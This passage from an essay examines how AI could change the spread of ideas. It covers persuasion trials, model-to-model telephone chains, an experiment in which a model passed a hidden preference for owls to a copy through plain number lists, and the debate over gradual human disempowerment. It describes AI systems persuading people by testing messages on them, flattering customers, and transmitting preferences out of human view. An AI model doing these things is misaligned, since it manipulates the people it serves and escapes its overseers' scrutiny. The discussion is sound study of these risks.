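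The participants were paid volunteers, and few people outside a study would spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger's chatbot. The trials are still good evidence that AI can do the old job of persuasion better than professionals can. But a human chose what the AI should argue for in every conversation, so the trials don't show an idea spreading without people.

### Stories retold by machines

Researchers use transmission chains to study how ideas change as they spread. Each participant retells what the previous one passed on, as in the game of telephone. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), researchers can learn about the biases of the people in the chain from what emerges after many retellings. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes mathematical models that likewise predict that, if each learner sees only the previous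 learner's version, the chain drifts towards what learners already expect and away from the evidence.

Suppose each retelling removes 5 percent of the difference between a story and the version the tellers would find most natural. Then 60 percent of the difference remains after ten retellings, and less than 1 percent after a hundred. People who retold a story once a week would take about two years to reach a hundred retellings, while language models could do it in minutes.

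Language models get some of their content biases from us. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave ChatGPT-3 material that earlier researchers had used with human participants. Like people, it favoured content that was negative, threatening or social, or that fitted gender stereotypes. They warn that models could magnify people's existing taste for appealing content that isn't necessarily informative or valuable. AI would then be strengthening an old misalignment, since the same biases help ghost stories spread.

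Other biases may depend on the model and on what its users ask for. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long they became. Some properties drifted towards a particular level, toxicity more strongly than length. The drift also depended on the starting text, the instructions and the model, so a company could change which properties of a text last through a chain by rewording an instruction.

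Models can also lose variety when they learn from one another's output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that by the tenth generation of such learning, plain word order and regular word forms dominated, and rare constructions were vulnerable. This also closely matched a pattern known from human language. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read either original texts or versions that AI had retold a hundred times. The paper describes the chain of retellings as a filter whose effects readers may not notice or may even reward.

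Some evidence suggests that AI models can transmit preferences in a way no human could follow. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a language model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training, although the lists never mentioned owls. This didn't generally work between different kinds of model, which limits how far such a preference could spread. But it is a new way to pass on a preference, since a person who read the numbers would have learned nothing about owls.

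These experiments show that ideas can pass between AI systems without people, but not that ideas can persist without people, because researchers started and ended every chain. Human involvement also complicates the evidence from outside the laboratory. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, and its agents were soon posting about a religion called Crustafarianism. But the security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents, and that humans could easily post as agents. A better test would let agents exchange a few hundred ideas, keep people out for several months, and record which ideas persisted and what they led the agents to do.

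### A belief with an outside source

The formula for a deadly belief assumed that only believers make converts. A belief with a persuasion rate of 0.5 a year and a loss rate of 0.6 therefore dies out. Now suppose that an outside source, which doesn't depend on the believers, adds 1,000 converts a year. The number of believers then settles where gains equal losses:

believers = converts from the source / (loss rate − persuasion rate)

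This gives 1,000 / (0.6 − 0.5), or 10,000 believers, as long as plenty of outsiders remain. In a year they persuade 5,000 people, the source adds 1,000, and 6,000 leave or die. As before, 0.2 of the loss rate comes from people leaving the belief or dying of ordinary causes, and the rest comes from deaths caused by the belief.

| Persuasion rate | Loss rate | Believers without a source | Believers with a source | Deaths it causes each year |
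|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | dies out | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | dies out | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| 0 | 5.0 | dies out | 200 | 960 |

With a source, a belief can persist no matter how deadly it is. The deadliest belief in the table kills the fewest people, because its believers die before they can recruit anyone, so only the people the source converts are at risk. The most deaths come from a belief that can almost sustain itself without the source.

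Books, newspapers and advertisements were already sources of this kind, as tobacco advertising and Kramer's witch-hunting manual show, so Kulveit's limit on harm had been weakening for centuries before AI. But people had to keep producing them, and printers had no reason to reissue a book they didn't expect to sell.

A book's text also stays the same when it fails to convince a reader. A ranked feed can choose among posts, but until recently people had to write them. AI can write new versions of a message, test them on people and keep the ones that work, so the source itself can evolve. If each month of testing made a source 5 percent more effective, its converts would rise from 1,000 a year to a rate of about 1,800 a year after one year and 3,200 after two, though the improvements would eventually run out.

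Converts may also lose interest much faster than in the table. If people kept changing their minds as quickly as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the loss rate would be about 2.3 a year, and the source in the first example would sustain about 560 believers instead of 10,000. However, that trial measured the remaining effect of one short conversation, and many people now talk to a chatbot every day.

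Someone also has to pay for the computers. If an idea spreads through AI because it persuades people to fund it, it still depends on human hosts, and ruining all of them would end its funding. But it could ruin people who don't fund it without losing that money, much as the doctrines that justified slavery ruined the enslaved. Human funders would stop mattering only if AI systems could earn and spend money for themselves.

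### Would buyers and voters keep control?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, agrees that ideas once had to keep people alive and productive, and that AI could remove this constraint. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that people could still constrain culture through what they buy. Even if AIs produce most songs, news and sermons, people with money will decide which ones to pay for. People who fall for a harmful idea will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish.

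Kulveit replied that economists usually take people's wants as given, whereas culture largely determines them. If AIs produce most of culture, they will shape what customers want. He also argued that being rich doesn't protect anyone from this influence. In his example, anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks about American politics, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people who run them. Davidson answered that people would still own the AIs that produce culture, and that an idea that made Musk much less productive would not be selected for.

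Davidson's argument works best for harms that are quick and easy to see. If a chatbot leaves its users unable to hold a job, their friends will notice. Cigarettes, by contrast, took decades to kill, and successful people smoked in the meantime. A belief that people should leave their wealth to AIs might have no visible victims for a generation. If everyone adopted it at about the same time, there would be nobody without the belief to compare them with. Customers also keep using products they would rather not have, as many TikTok users seem to.

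Davidson expects AI to concentrate wealth among a small fraction of people. Their demand might stop culture from turning entirely against humanity, but would do little to make culture serve everyone else.

Votes may not be enough either. Kulveit writes that the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle. He may be right, since most men seem to have been believers. But some killed their cattle because relatives threatened them, and a secret ballot would have protected those people. Voting is a better defence against a belief that people are afraid to question than against one that most of them sincerely hold.

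Another commenter on Davidson's essay recalls that the French court read Voltaire, despite his hostility to it, because few writers were as witty. With AI, even a poorly funded group could produce arguments as entertaining as its rivals', so readers would not have to read hostile arguments to be entertained. This is a good reason to doubt that whoever produces the most culture will win. But readers who can choose freely may choose flattery. Davidson describes how firms could end up selling AIs that tell customers what they want to hear, because few people would pay for unwelcome news about the distant future. He found this story more convincing than he expected, though still not likely.

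He also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The researchers who raised this problem are less hopeful, and *Position*, a conference version of their paper, says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Experience with cigarettes and social media suggests that people do respond, but often decades late.

### Indifferent ideas

Removing a limit on harm doesn't by itself make ideas harmful. A reader of Kulveit's essay pointed out that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa minds to spread, yet nobody expects them to evolve in ways that harm the Xhosa. Similarly, most animal viruses never make a person ill. Ideas that spread among AIs might be tricks for formatting data, or obsessions that mean nothing to us.

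This objection is right that we have no reason to expect hostility, but Kulveit's argument needs only that some ideas will happen to be harmful and that their effect on people will no longer weed them out. Indifference becomes dangerous when people and AIs need the same things. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, gave Rob Wiblin an example in a 2025 interview. A few people live comfortably on an acre of land, and in the surrounding economy this comes to be seen as "criminally decadent" because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds. The shortage of land and energy creates the conflict, and culture supplies a justification. The example therefore depends on people having already lost economic and political power, which Davidson disputes.

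Kulveit and colleagues also mostly assume that economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with people today. In a footnote, they say they aren't claiming that these systems are just or fully satisfy what people want, only that AI threatens the alignment there is. That claim is enough to argue that AI could make things worse, but not to work out how much people would lose. The loss depends on how much protection people got from being needed as hosts, and girls with bound feet got very little.

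### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks history suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He expects groups that live off AI to clash with groups that have lost work or independence to it, and he thinks the United States, Europe and China will follow different paths. He adds that the greatest disruption might come from people's expectations of advanced AI, before it arrives.

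This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends current trends, but it is more convincing about jobs than about culture. A farm worker in 1830 knew which machine had taken his winter work, but someone whose opinions have shifted during a pleasant conversation may not feel wronged. In the donation experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research which found that labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive.

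People may still come to disapprove of taking moral or political advice from a chatbot, and such a norm could spread as the norm against smoking indoors did. As Jedlička says, how people respond to AI depends on what they think of it, but AIs can also persuade people to change their opinion of it.

### Correcting old mistakes

AI could also bring culture closer to people's interests. Many harmful customs lasted because nobody could see their effects. A mother in Sichuan deciding whether to bind her daughter's feet, for example, had no figures on whether women with natural feet found husbands. An AI with access to such evidence could explain it to someone in her position at almost no cost and answer her own doubts, as AI did in the trials with people who believed conspiracy theories.

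Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, since it works mainly by supplying information. They add that accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. The fair comparison is with what people would otherwise have heard, much of which would also have been selective or misleading. Davidson goes further, arguing that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to let AIs that share our aims make decisions for us.

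His case depends on the AIs having those aims, but even honest, well-meaning AIs could create a problem if everyone relied on the same one. The doctors deciding whether to adopt a new operation did only slightly better by copying one another than by judging alone. An AI that was right 90 percent of the time would help them much more. But if they all followed it, they would all make the same mistake in one case out of ten, and no doctor nearby would be doing anything different. A hundred doctors would do better than the AI by pooling their independent clues.

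A second AI might miss the mistake if it had learned from the first one's output. The doctors should therefore keep recording their own patients' results and checking the AI's advice against them, as Pierre Louis did with bleeding.
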